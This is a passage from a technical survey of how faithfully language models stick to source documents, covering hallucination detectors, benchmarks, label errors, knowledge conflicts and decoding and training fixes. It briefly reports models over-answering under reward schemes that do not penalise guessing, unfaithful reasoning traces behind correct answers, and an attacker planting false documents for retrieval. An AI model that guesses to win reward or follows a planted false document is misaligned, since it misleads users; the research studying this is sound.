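*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced a small model for the checking step. Its developers had GPT-4 write realistic factual errors and trained the model on them, so that it would check every fact in a claim and combine evidence from several sentences. Checking the two weeks requires combining evidence in this way. The best version had 770 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and matched GPT-4's accuracy at 1/400 of the cost. A later version has 7 billion parameters.

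Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, tackle scattered evidence by cutting the source up several times over. Their detector, HallDetect, divides it into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 chunks, making 31 in all, and an entailment model compares each claim with every chunk. The score for a claim is

score = highest support from any chunk − highest contradiction from any chunk

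The two maximums can come from different chunks. If HallDetect cut the pool notice in half, the two dates would be in different halves, but the undivided notice has both, so the claim about two weeks could still score well. The claim about the burst pipe might get 0.02 for support and 0.95 for contradiction, a score of −0.93. HallDetect flags the whole answer if any claim scores zero or below. A claim that the source never mentions gets little support and little contradiction, so its score is close to zero, which helps an auditor tell an addition from a contradiction.

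HallDetect also copies claims word for word, because a model that paraphrases them might correct "pipe" to "pump". It beat methods that use similar amounts of computation on three of four test sets. Oukelmoun and colleagues ran everything on compressed models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and one consumer graphics card, and they don't claim to beat the large commercial models.

### Trained detectors

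Vectara's HHEM takes the source and the answer and returns a verdict without splitting either into claims. It could at best mark the pool answer as hallucinated, without singling out the pipe. Vectara used HHEM for its original leaderboard and keeps most of the training details confidential. HHEM has been downloaded more than 3.5 million times, and the open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, has only 110 million parameters.

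FaithLens, a detector with 8 billion parameters, gives a reason for its verdict. To train it, Si, Wang and colleagues (*FaithLens*, 2025) had a large model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write an explanation and a verdict for each of 52,000 public training examples. They discarded any example where the verdict disagreed with the existing label, then any whose explanation didn't make a small model more likely to give the right label. They also filtered for variety. Training on the remaining 28,000 examples produced a better detector than training on the full set (86.4% against 81.2% on their tests).

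A second round of training rewarded FaithLens for correct verdicts and for explanations that led a weaker model to the correct verdict. In the pool example, a useful explanation would be that the notice blames a pump and doesn't mention a pipe. GPT-4.1 rated FaithLens's explanations at 90.4 out of 100 on average, compared with 94.4 for GPT-5.2's. It rated only explanations of correct verdicts, so the ratings don't show how convincing a detector's explanations are when its verdict is wrong.

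### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted with the source and the answer and asked for a verdict. It can read the whole notice, work out that 4 March to 18 March is two weeks, and detect that the cause is wrong. But its verdict on the same answer can change from one run to the next.

ChainPoll uses that variation. Friel and Sanyal had GPT-3.5 Turbo reason step by step before answering yes or no to whether an answer contained a hallucination, usually five times. The score is the share of "yes" answers, so if four of five runs find a hallucination in the pool answer, it scores 0.8, and the threshold for flagging an answer can be adjusted. On Friel and Sanyal's own test sets, two of which concern factuality, ChainPoll had an AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.673 for the next best method. Polling reduces only random errors, so if a judge misreads "fortnight" the same way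 every time, all five votes will be wrong.

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) present FaithJudge, a method that gives the judge other models' summaries of the same article as worked examples, along with human notes on their errors. If an annotator had already marked "a burst pipe closed the pool" as an error in another model's answer, the judge would easily catch it in this answer.

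Tamber and colleagues tested a judge model on *FaithBench*, which has ten summaries of each article, by showing it nine annotated summaries and asking it to assess the tenth. OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% with these examples, compared with at most 68.8% without them. With the examples, it correctly flagged 322 of 396 clearly unfaithful summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones. Taking a majority vote among several judges did not help. The method requires people to first annotate several answers to the same source, which is practical for a leaderboard with fixed articles but not for a user who has just uploaded a contract.

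### How often the detectors are right

Tamber and colleagues also ran many detectors on the same four sets of summaries, which makes the results easier to compare than scores from separate papers. These are average balanced accuracies, first with the summary split into claims and then with the summary whole:

| Detector | Parameters | By claim | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | 67.1% | 65.8% |
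| AlignScore (large) | 355 million | 65.2% | 58.3% |
| MiniCheck (RoBERTa version) | 355 million | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| MiniCheck (7B version) | 7 billion | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| o3-mini as judge | not public | 72.1% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o as judge | not public | 73.0% | 77.4% |

Splitting the summary helped the small detectors, AlignScore most of all, but the larger ones did better with the whole summary. The two judges had a different prompt for each column, so the prompts may explain part of the difference between their columns. Si and colleagues found that splitting changed no detector's average by more than half a point, but their test items were already single claims.

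Four test sets supply most of the evidence on detectors. They differ in length, labels and scoring:

| Test set | Source length | Answers | Who labelled them | Best detector score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithBench | Half the passages have 106 to 380 words | Summaries by 10 models, on articles where detectors disagreed | 11 people, mostly specialists in hallucination | 84% balanced accuracy (FaithJudge) |
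| RAGTruth | Question-answering part: median 1,200 characters, longest 2,800 | Almost 18,000, by 6 models | Human annotators, who marked the exact words | Summaries: 85% balanced accuracy (GPT-4o). Questions: F1 of 0.67 (fine-tuned Mistral 7B) |
| LLM-AggreFact | Varies across its 11 datasets | Claims from news, meetings, RAG and other tasks | People, under each dataset's own rules | 86% macro-F1 (FaithLens), on a cleaned version plus one other dataset |
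| Trivia+ | Median 2,800 characters, mean 9,300, longest 94,000 | Answers to questions, by 3 models | 18 trained annotators, up to 6 per sentence | F1 of 0.69 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge) |

The scores in the last column aren't comparable with each other.

Detectors score low on FaithBench partly because of how its articles were chosen. FaithBench ran five popular detectors on summaries from the Vectara leaderboard and kept the articles whose summaries produced the most disagreement. When detectors disagree about a summary, at least one of them must be wrong. No detector got above 58% balanced accuracy in the original study, which is close to guessing, but they may do better on ordinary summaries. Tamber and colleagues later got 62.5% from GPT-4o, up from 56%, with a prompt from the same earlier study. They left borderline cases out of the test, which probably explains some of the gain.

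RAGTruth is large enough to train detectors as well as test them, with 15,090 training examples and 2,700 test examples according to *LUMINA* (2025). Niu and colleagues found that a relatively small model trained on it could compete with prompted GPT-4. But HHEM-2.1-Open, which was trained on RAGTruth and other data, reached only 64% balanced accuracy on whole summaries from RAGTruth.

FaithLens scored 86.4% in Si and colleagues' tests, against 86.1% for GPT-5.2 and 80.7% for MiniCheck. With about 1,200 test items, a gap of 0.3 points is too small to show that FaithLens is better than GPT-5.2. Checking all the items cost $0.10 in computing with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. Both scored 82.9% on the extra dataset, HoVer, which requires combining evidence from several places, like the two dates in the pool notice. MiniCheck scored 74.9% and AlignScore 73.3%, so the smaller detectors are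 still weak at combining evidence.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) built the Trivia+ dataset because existing datasets had short sources. Their best judge flagged 82% of the unfaithful answers, but 40% of the answers it flagged were faithful. They also trained a detector separately on each dataset. Its F1 score was 0.996 on HaluEval, where the errors were generated deliberately, but less than 0.7 on RAGTruth and Trivia+, where they occurred naturally.

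To find likely hallucinations for Trivia+, Chen and colleagues selected questions where one model's answer had a ROUGE score below 0.1 against the reference. But their annotators judged about 65% of the answers in the finished set to be faithful. The filter used answers from only one of the three models, but the result is another sign that a low ROUGE score is weak evidence of hallucination.

### Disputed cases and wrong labels

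A detector's score also depends on the people who wrote the labels. FaithBench has three labels for problems in a summary:

- **Questionable** means that readers could reasonably disagree. "The pool was shut for half of March" might qualify, since the closure lasted 14 of 31 days.
- **Benign** means that the source doesn't support a detail, but common knowledge does and a reader would accept it. An example is "The pump, which circulates the water, had failed."
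- **Unwanted** covers clear contradictions and unsupported claims that aren't true either, such as the burst pipe.

The annotators agreed fairly well when they only had to separate unwanted from consistent summaries, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.748 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Alpha fell to 0.58 when "questionable" was included as a third category. This lower figure was measured after discussion. In the first round, when annotators worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as zero.

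A model's hallucination rate and ranking can depend on which labels are counted. On these deliberately difficult articles, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries had an unwanted hallucination, which placed it fourth of ten models. Counting questionable and benign cases too raises the figure to 84% and places it joint seventh.

Some benchmark labels are wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) studied 1,749 examples from LLM-AggreFact and three other datasets, after removing statements that nobody could check, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." They used language models to find suspicious labels, and people then inspected 344 of them. Of the 1,749 examples, 117 (6.7%) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. One was ambiguous because the article didn't say whether "Red Devils" meant Manchester United.

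Suppose a detector has a true accuracy of *a*, and a share *e* of the labels are wrong at random. Then

measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If 6.7% of the labels were wrong at random, a perfect detector would score 93%, one with a true accuracy of 95% would score 89%, and one with a true accuracy of 85% would score 80%. Random label errors therefore lower every score, and the best detectors' scores most.

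Seo and colleagues saw this pattern when they corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous cases. OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7% to 85.4% macro-F1, while MiniCheck rose only from 73.4% to 81.2% and fell from second place to fifth of nine. But their search for label errors could only find those where the verdict of at least one of four language models differed from the label. It would have missed any error that all four models also made, so the cleaned set may favour language models somewhat.

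*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) supports the view that inaccurate labels can make correct judgements look wrong. Where language models and crowd workers disagreed about summaries, expert labels clearly favoured the models. *Verify with Caution* (2025), a study of automatic checkers that used LLM-AggreFact, assumed its human labels were accurate and names this as a limitation.

Labels written by a language model can make a detector look more accurate than it is. Chen and colleagues had a commercial model label the Trivia+ dataset, and it was right only 75% of the time. A judge with three examples in its prompt had an F1 of 0.93 against those labels but only 0.69 against the human labels. The judge and the labeller probably made many of the same mistakes, which counted as correct under the model's labels. As expected, randomly flipping 15% of the human labels lowered the judge's F1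 to 0.61.

### Checking against a long source

Chen and colleagues also divided their Trivia+ results by the length of the source. These are F1 scores:

| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| The same judge with three examples | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |

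All the detectors had much lower F1 scores on sources longer than 5,000 characters, which is only about two pages of print. F1 also depends on how common unfaithful answers are, so if the long sources produced fewer of them, part of the drop is unrelated to how well the detectors read long text. The labels for long sources may also be less accurate. During training, individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the long sources.

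Many small detectors limit how much text they can take in. Typical entailment models read about 512 tokens at once, or fewer than 400 words. If the software cuts off the rest, a claim whose evidence comes later looks like an addition to the source. For example, a detector that read only the first two sentences of the pool notice would wrongly flag the claim that lessons restart. Chen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's attention, but it couldn't process 14% to 22% of the Trivia+ answers because the sources were too long.

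Cutting the source into chunks avoids the length limit, but it separates evidence that belongs together and creates more opportunities for error. If an entailment model had a 1% chance of reporting a false contradiction in each chunk, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one over 31 chunks would be 1 − 0.99³¹, or about 27%. HallDetect's real risk is probably lower because its chunks overlap, and strong support elsewhere can outweigh a weak false alarm. HallDetect also uses a fixed number of chunks, so longer sources produce longer chunks. For the longest source in Trivia+, which has 94,000 characters, even the smallest chunk would have nearly 6,000 characters, well over the usual input length for an entailment model.

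A large language model can take in the whole source, but checking one answer against a 20,000-token report means processing at least 20,000 tokens. Polling the model five times raises the total to 100,000, and checking 20 claims separately, once each, takes 400,000, unless the provider lets the software reuse the part of the input that stays the same. HallDetect uses a generative model only to split the short answer into claims. A much smaller entailment model then compares those claims with the source.

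### Which detector for which use

For a service that checks many answers against short passages, a trained detector with 7 or 8 billion parameters is the sensible default. FaithLens has the best published results of this group and costs less than 1% as much as GPT-5.2. A small entailment detector such as HallDetect is a better choice when documents must stay on site and the only hardware is an ordinary graphics card. Small detectors should get the answer one claim at a time.

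For long documents, the best-supported method is to have a strong language model read the whole source and judge the whole answer. In Chen and colleagues' study, the performance of such a judge dropped least on long sources. That judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model, and newer ones may lose less. Accuracy also depends heavily on which model is the judge. On one English test in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which covers more than faithfulness to a source, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 85% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 71%. Results are mixed on whether examples in the prompt help. Nine examples improved almost every model that Seo and colleagues tried, but three made no difference overall on Trivia+.

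FaithJudge suits a comparison of many models on a fixed set of documents, where the annotation is worth the effort. When a person will review the flags, a detector that identifies the claim and the passage is worth choosing even if it is somewhat less accurate, because a verdict alone on a long answer leaves the reviewer to repeat the search.

None of these test sets will match a particular company's documents, so the company still needs to test the detector on its own data. Measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within 8 points either way requires about 100 unfaithful answers. If 5% of answers are unfaithful, someone would have to read about 2,000 to find that many. It takes less work to label a sample of the answers the detector flags, which gives its precision, and a separate random sample of those it passes, which gives a rough idea of how much it misses.

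## Why would a model depart from text it has been given?

A model can depart from the source text because its parametric knowledge favours a different answer, because the source lacks the answer and the model supplies one anyway, or because too little information from the source reaches its next-token prediction. Training affects how often each happens. Some of the evidence is causal, from experiments in which changing the passage, the network or the training changes the answers. The rest is correlational, such as measurements of network activity that tend to differ between faithful and unfaithful answers.

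### Sources that contradict what the model learned

A model can depart from a source when its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training, overrides the text. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* by editing passages to contradict what a model had learned. In a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in April 1917, they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" and asked whom the US fought in the First World War. The model still answered "Germany".

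They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, and calculated

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

Suppose a model reads 100 edited passages and gives the original answer for 20, the substituted answer for 50 and something else for 30. Its ratio is 20/70, or 29%.

Longpre and colleagues mainly tested versions of T5, an older language model, which they trained to answer questions from one retrieved passage. A model trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, reverted to the original answer for up to 20% of the edited passages. One trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, did so for up to 75%. Models reverted most often on questions from the training data, and larger models had higher memorisation ratios. These results are good causal evidence because only the name changed,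 although some edits made the passages awkward. People found the substituted answer 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the original answers.

Training also affects whether a model relies on the passage or on its memory. A model trained on many retrieved passages that lack the answer may learn to rely on memory. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports memorisation ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on another dataset for a model that saw several passages per question during training. When Longpre and colleagues trained on the edited passages, where the memorised answer is always wrong, reversion to memorised answers fell to negligible levels.

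Swapping one name leaves clues, since the rest of the passage still describes a war with Germany. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) used fluent passages that a language model had written to support a false answer. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), models followed such a passage about 96% of the time when it was the only source. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference from the 2021 results to the passages' coherence. That is plausible, but the models also differed, and no experiment in the 2026 paper varies coherence.

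Jeripity Venkata did test five more recent models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each "document" was a single sentence asserting a wrong answer, such as the wrong director for a film. These are the shares of questions on which each model adopted the wrong answer:

| Model | Document alone | After the model's own answer, obscure facts | After the model's own answer, famous facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
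|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

When given only the document, most of the models nearly always followed it. They followed it less often if they had already answered the question in an earlier turn, especially when the fact was famous. But the prompt in that condition also included the words "New source disagrees", which may explain part of the drop. The models knew the right answer to only 40% to 62% of the questions, so the document often contradicted a guess rather than something the model knew.

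The link between a fact's fame and a model's resistance to persuasion is correlational, because famous facts may differ from obscure ones in other ways. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes work in which models were hardest to persuade about facts that change over time or that people dispute, and this property predicted resistance better than fame did. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect using the number of edits to each subject's Wikidata entry, but the questions were mostly about stable facts.

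The instruction in the prompt had the largest effect. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the document essentially every time on 100 of the questions. It therefore makes sense to include this instruction when the answer should come from the source.

Models are less faithful to longer passages. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) also told models to use only the passage. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3.6-27B answered 90% of questions correctly from accurate passages, but gave the passage's answer only 54% of the time when the passage contradicted the facts. For Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 85% and 42%. The near-perfect results with one-sentence documents probably overstate how closely models follow ordinary text.

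### Passages that lack the answer or contradict themselves

The best-known test of these situations is the benchmark that Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) introduced in *FaithEval*. They used a language model to write or alter passages in three ways and told 18 models to answer using only the passage:

| Passage | Example | Expected answer | Questions | Results in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
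| Unanswerable | It gives commuting figures for 2015, but the question is about 2009 | "Unknown" | 2,400 | Accuracy 14 to 68 points lower than on the original passages |
| Inconsistent | Two documents give different names for the tiger in *Life of Pi* | "Conflict" | 1,500 | Phi-3 models averaged 6%, GPT-4 models 89% |
| Counterfactual | Wood is magnetic | The passage's false answer | 1,000 | GPT-4o scored 47.5% |

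A model can be good at answering questions from a passage but bad at abstaining when the passage doesn't contain the answer. Phi-3-medium answered 75.8% of questions correctly from the original passages, close to the best model, but abstained on only 7.4% of the unanswerable ones. Asking models to explain their reasoning helped, though the best score was still only 71.8%.

Models struggled to notice the conflict in the inconsistent passages. Most did no worse on the altered document alone than on the original. The instruction to answer "conflict" also lowered accuracy on ordinary passages, from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o.

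The counterfactual result is harder to interpret. GPT-4o got 96.3% of the same science questions right without a passage, so it had learned the facts, and people could find the passage's answer 95% of the time. But the false claims contradict schoolbook science, and a model may reject them because they are absurd. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) found that five recent models accepted FaithEval's false claims less often than more plausible ones about psychology, economics or health. A low score on this part of FaithEval may therefore exaggerate how often a model would override an ordinary document. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training frontier models, uses FaithEval's unanswerable and inconsistent questions but leaves out the counterfactual ones.

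FaithEval also doesn't score its unanswerable questions against matched answerable ones, so a model that abstains on everything would get full marks on the unanswerable set. Zhang, Peng and colleagues avoid this in their benchmark, PFaithBench, by giving each question two nearly identical passages, one with the key fact and one without. A faithful model answers from the first and abstains on the second. The researchers call answering without the fact "over-answering" and abstaining despite having it "over-abstention".

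They report that 35 of the 39 models they tested leaned towards over-answering, though the averages in their table give 34. They count most Qwen models twice, with reasoning on and off. Gemma 4 31B, for example, answered 23% of the questions whose passage lacked the fact and abstained on 7% of those whose passage contained it. Olmo-3-7B had the opposite problem, answering 12% of the first group and abstaining on 48% of the second.

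Some of the invented answers were correct. Because the passage no longer contained the fact, these answers must have come from what the model learned in training or from a lucky guess. Every model gave some correct answers of this kind, and within most model families the larger models gave more.

### How information from the source reaches the answer

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each with attention heads and a feed-forward network. To predict the next token, each head gives a weight to every token so far, and the weights add up to 1. The head mixes information from those tokens in proportion to their weights and adds the result to the model's running calculation. If a head puts a weight of 0.9 on "Taiwan", most of what it adds will be information about that word.

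A feed-forward network processes each position separately and can't read the other tokens directly. Its weights appear to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. In the example from Longpre and colleagues, some attention heads may raise the probability of "Taiwan" while feed-forward layers raise the probability of "Germany". The model gives whichever answer receives the larger combined contribution.

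Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found that fewer than 5% of a model's attention heads, which they called retrieval heads, do most of the copying of information from the source. Disabling these heads made models miss information in the source and hallucinate, while disabling other heads at random did not. This is causal evidence that faithful answers depend on retrieval heads, but it doesn't show how often those heads fail in normal use.

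ReDeEP, a detector that Sun and colleagues published in 2025, measures how much the attention heads that copy from the source contribute to each answer, and how much certain feed-forward layers add from knowledge stored in the model's parameters. In unfaithful answers, the heads tended to contribute too little and the layers too much. That finding is correlational, but Sun and colleagues also strengthened the heads and weakened the layers as the model wrote, and this reduced hallucinations.

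Chuang and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler measure in *Lookback Lens*. For each head and each new token, they calculated

lookback ratio = attention to source / (attention to source + attention to new text)

where each quantity is the average weight per token and the new text is what the model has written so far. A head that gives an average weight of 0.003 to source tokens and 0.001 to new ones has a ratio of 0.75. A lower ratio means that the head relies more on the answer so far and less on the source.

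Chuang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict from all the heads' ratios whether a span of the answer was unfaithful. It did about as well as detectors that used the model's full internal state or a separate entailment model, and a version trained on one model also worked on a larger one without retraining. The ratio is therefore quite informative about faithfulness, but low attention to the source may not cause the errors. A model may attend to the source less because it already has another answer. Using the classifier to choose between candidate continuations reduced hallucinations in summaries, but choosing a better candidate doesn't change the attention that produced it.

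The roles of attention heads aren't fixed. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes experiments in which "context heads", which steer the answer towards the source, and "memory heads", which steer it towards learned facts, switched roles when the conflict between the source and learned facts changed slightly. Adjusting one head may therefore correct the answer to one question but worsen the answer to another.

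### What training rewards

Next-token prediction favours plausible text whether or not the source supports it, and preference tuning can make this worse. In preference tuning, people or another model compare pairs of replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If the judges prefer complete answers over admissions of ignorance, the model will learn to give complete answers.

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect when a wrong answer scores no worse than an abstention. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. A model with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so abstaining scores better.

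Zhang, Peng and colleagues suggest that rewards of the first kind explain why so many models over-answer. They did not test this explanation on the training of existing models, but one comparison is consistent with it. When the passage lacked the fact asked for, Qwen3.6-27B answered 28% of questions with reasoning off and 57% with reasoning on. Over-answering rose with reasoning on in 10 of the 12 Qwen models they tested both ways. Reasoning models also tend to hallucinate more in summaries. But reasoning may itself make a model more likely to find some answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

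Their own training experiments are stronger evidence. They rewarded small models for abstaining when the passage lacked the key fact and penalised them for answering. When the passage contained it, correct answers earned 1 point, wrong answers 0 and abstentions −1. The results depended heavily on the training examples. In one run, all the answerable questions were "multi-hop" (they required facts from several places) and all the unanswerable ones needed only one fact. Llama-3.1-8B apparently learned to recognise the type of question, and then answered 63% of the multi-hop questions whose passage lacked a fact. With the types reversed, it abstained on 96% of the multi-hop questions it could have answered.

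Using both versions of each passage largely fixed the problem. On multi-hop questions, Llama's over-answering fell from 57% to 18%, while over-abstention rose from 6.5% to 10.6%. A larger share of answerable examples made models answer more often, including when they shouldn't, and a larger share of unanswerable ones made them abstain too much. Developers can therefore change the balance between answering and abstaining, though reducing one error tends to increase the other.

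Rewarding only the final answer can also leave bad reasoning in place. The *GRACE* benchmark (2026) applies the usual faithfulness test to each reasoning step as well as to the answer. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) checked the reasoning of small models on NewsQA. A DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters gave faithful answers 67.4% of the time, but only 6% of its reasoning traces were faithful in every sentence. Counting only the steps that mattered most to the answer raised the share of faithful traces to 39%.

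The 6% figure is so low partly because one unfaithful sentence makes a whole trace count as unfaithful, and some of those sentences are incidental. The rate per sentence is more informative. Of the reasoning sentences behind correct answers, 21% were unfaithful, compared with 41% behind incorrect ones. The model could still reach a correct answer through knowledge from training or a shortcut. To see whether the unfaithful steps mattered, Nie and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on them. The tested model gave unfaithful answers to 59% of these questions, but that figure is inflated because the researchers kept only the hardest of every five.

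Nie and colleagues then trained the model with a reward for correct answers only. Its answers became more faithful, but its reasoning became less faithful. This is causal evidence that such a reward can reinforce unfaithful reasoning steps. Their alternative, FaithRL, uses Vectara's HHEM detector to score each sentence of the reasoning. When HHEM flags a sentence, the model tries again from the point before it, and training compares the two attempts.

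FaithRL reduced the share of unfaithful sentences in the reasoning behind correct answers from 21% to 7.5%. Across five datasets, it raised the share of faithful answers from 66% to 80%. Despite the extra checking, training a similar model, Qwen3-1.7B, took 29 GPU hours instead of 36 because its reasoning became much shorter. But HHEM makes many mistakes, and another language model judged the results, so the true improvement may be different.

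### Adjusting the model's next-token scores

If parametric knowledge causes unfaithful answers, subtracting its influence should reduce them. Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this without retraining the model. For each possible next token, the model produces a logit, a raw score that the software converts into a probability. The method runs the model with and without the source and calculates

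score = (1 + a) × logit with source − a × logit without source

where *a* sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the two candidate answers have these logits:

| Candidate | With source | Without source | Score when a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source's answer | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
| The memorised answer | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2 × 2.2 − 3.0 = 1.4 |

Without the correction, the memorised answer would score higher, 2.2 against 2.0. With it, the source's answer scores higher, and if these were the only two candidates, its probability would rise from 45% to 89%. In this example, any value of *a* above about 0.09 puts the source's answer ahead.

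The correction can also produce a wrong answer when the source and the model's knowledge agree. Suppose the right answer has logits of 4.0 with the source and 3.9 without it, while a wrong word has 3.0 and 0.5. The correction raises the right answer's score to only 4.1 but the wrong word's to 5.5. A test should therefore include sources that agree with the model as well as ones that contradict it. *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for such techniques that includes helpful, conflicting and irrelevant passages.

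Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Fidelity Boosting*, take a gentler approach. Their method adds a bonus to the logit of every token that appears in the source and subtracts nothing. In the simplest version the bonus is fixed. In the example above, a bonus of 1 would raise the source's answer from 2.0 to 3.0 and leave the memorised answer at 2.2. A second version adjusts the bonus to the source's influence:

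bonus = minimum + (maximum − minimum) × D

D measures how much the source changes the model's next-token probabilities, from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap between the probabilities with and without it). A third version gives larger bonuses to source tokens that seem more relevant, based on attention and similarity in meaning.

Here are results for Llama-3-8B, with the second version of Context-Fidelity Boosting. AdaCAD is a variant of context-aware decoding that adjusts *a* automatically. The summary scores come from FactKB, an automatic measure of factual consistency, and the question scores measure accuracy. The conflicting passages are edited, like those Longpre and colleagues created.

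| Method | CNN/Daily Mail summaries | XSum summaries | Questions, agreeing passages | Questions, conflicting passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | 94.6 | 45.8 | 66.8% | 58.5% |
| AdaCAD | 87.7 | 42.8 | 48.4% | 86.5% |
| Context-Fidelity Boosting | 97.2 | 66.9 | 73.1% | 34.9% |

Boosting did best on summaries and on passages that agreed with the model's parametric knowledge, but worst by far on passages that conflicted with it. The other two methods, which subtract the influence of that knowledge, did better on the conflicting passages. This fits the idea that parametric knowledge is the main problem in a direct conflict. In summaries, giving extra weight to the source's own words seems to help more. But the main results include no scores for ordinary decoding, so they don't show how much any of the three methods improves on it.

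Boosting also can't distinguish an answer from other words in the same source. In one example from Zhang, Ye and colleagues, a passage gives the Great Wall's length as 21,196 km and mentions the earlier estimate of 8,850 km. Ordinary decoding gave the old figure and boosting gave the new one, but a fixed bonus would apply equally to both numbers.

Context-aware decoding runs the model a second time for every token, which roughly doubles the computation needed to write an answer. Zhang, Ye and colleagues estimate its overhead at less than 0.002%, which evidently leaves out this second run. Their own method compares the two runs only once, at the start of the answer. Both methods require access to the model's logits, so they are hard to use with a commercial model available only through its provider's service.

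### Training models to prefer the source

Context-DPO (2025), by Bi and colleagues, changes the model's weights instead. It uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Here, the preferred reply follows a passage that contradicts the facts, and the other gives the memorised answer. Bi and colleagues report that adherence to the passage improved by 35% to 280% across several open models, with no loss of general writing ability. These are relative gains, so a rise from 20% to 76% would count as 280%.

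The success of this training is further causal evidence that a model's preference for the source depends on what training rewards. But the examples only teach the model to choose the passage over its own knowledge, not to abstain when the passage has no answer. Experiments on PFaithBench suggest that training only on answerable passages makes over-answering worse, so developers would be wise to include unanswerable ones too.

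### When the source is wrong

Someone who asks what a contract says wants its actual terms, mistakes included, but someone who asks a medical question and attaches a leaflet with the wrong dose probably doesn't want the model to repeat that dose. FaithEval counts it as a success when a model follows a false passage, while Luo and colleagues count it as a failure if the model does so without comment.

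Luo and colleagues used 86 questions in psychology, economics and health that all five models tested could reliably answer without help. A language model wrote a document for each question arguing for a plausible wrong answer. On multiple-choice versions of these questions, the models usually adopted the document's answer. Across these and two older sets of questions, including FaithEval, only about a third of replies mentioned a conflict. Models that mentioned it were more likely to keep the right answer, though both could result from greater confidence in the fact.

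Gemini and two open models noted the conflict in their reasoning considerably more often than in the reply to the user. Many services hide the reasoning, so their users would not see the warning. Luo and colleagues also gave the models realistic tasks, such as drafting an official leaflet from the document. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other models. GPT-5.4 took on the work more often, and when it did, it corrected the false claim more often than any other model.

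A model told to ignore a document can still be misled by errors in it. Jeripity Venkata cites a result from *Task Matters* (2025) in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions it was meant to answer from its own knowledge fell from 89% to 34% when the prompt included a plausible false passage. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by planting a false document where a search step will find it.

*Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) criticises existing remedies for always favouring either the source or the model's memory, and proposes adjusting the balance between them to suit each conflict. Luo and colleagues recommend that the model point out the conflict and make clear which claims come from the document and which from its own knowledge, so that the reader can check them. Disclosure seems the better aim for most uses, because it keeps the answer faithful to the source without hiding a likely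 error.

Jeripity Venkata suggests telling models to check unverified documents against their own knowledge, but has not tested this against deliberate attacks. The instruction could also cause errors when the document is right and the model's knowledge is out of date. For example, a model might silently change the prices in a new price list to last year's, which is the kind of error that context-aware decoding and Context-DPO try to prevent.

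## What changes when the source is long?

Most models become less faithful as the source gets longer, but the size of the drop varies widely. Some are nearly as reliable at the limit of their context window as on a short report, while others invent answers at lengths they officially support.

When a source is longer, the evidence may be further from the question, more text surrounds it, and an answer may need facts from more places. The answer is often longer too. Each of these changes can cause errors on its own, and the remedies differ.

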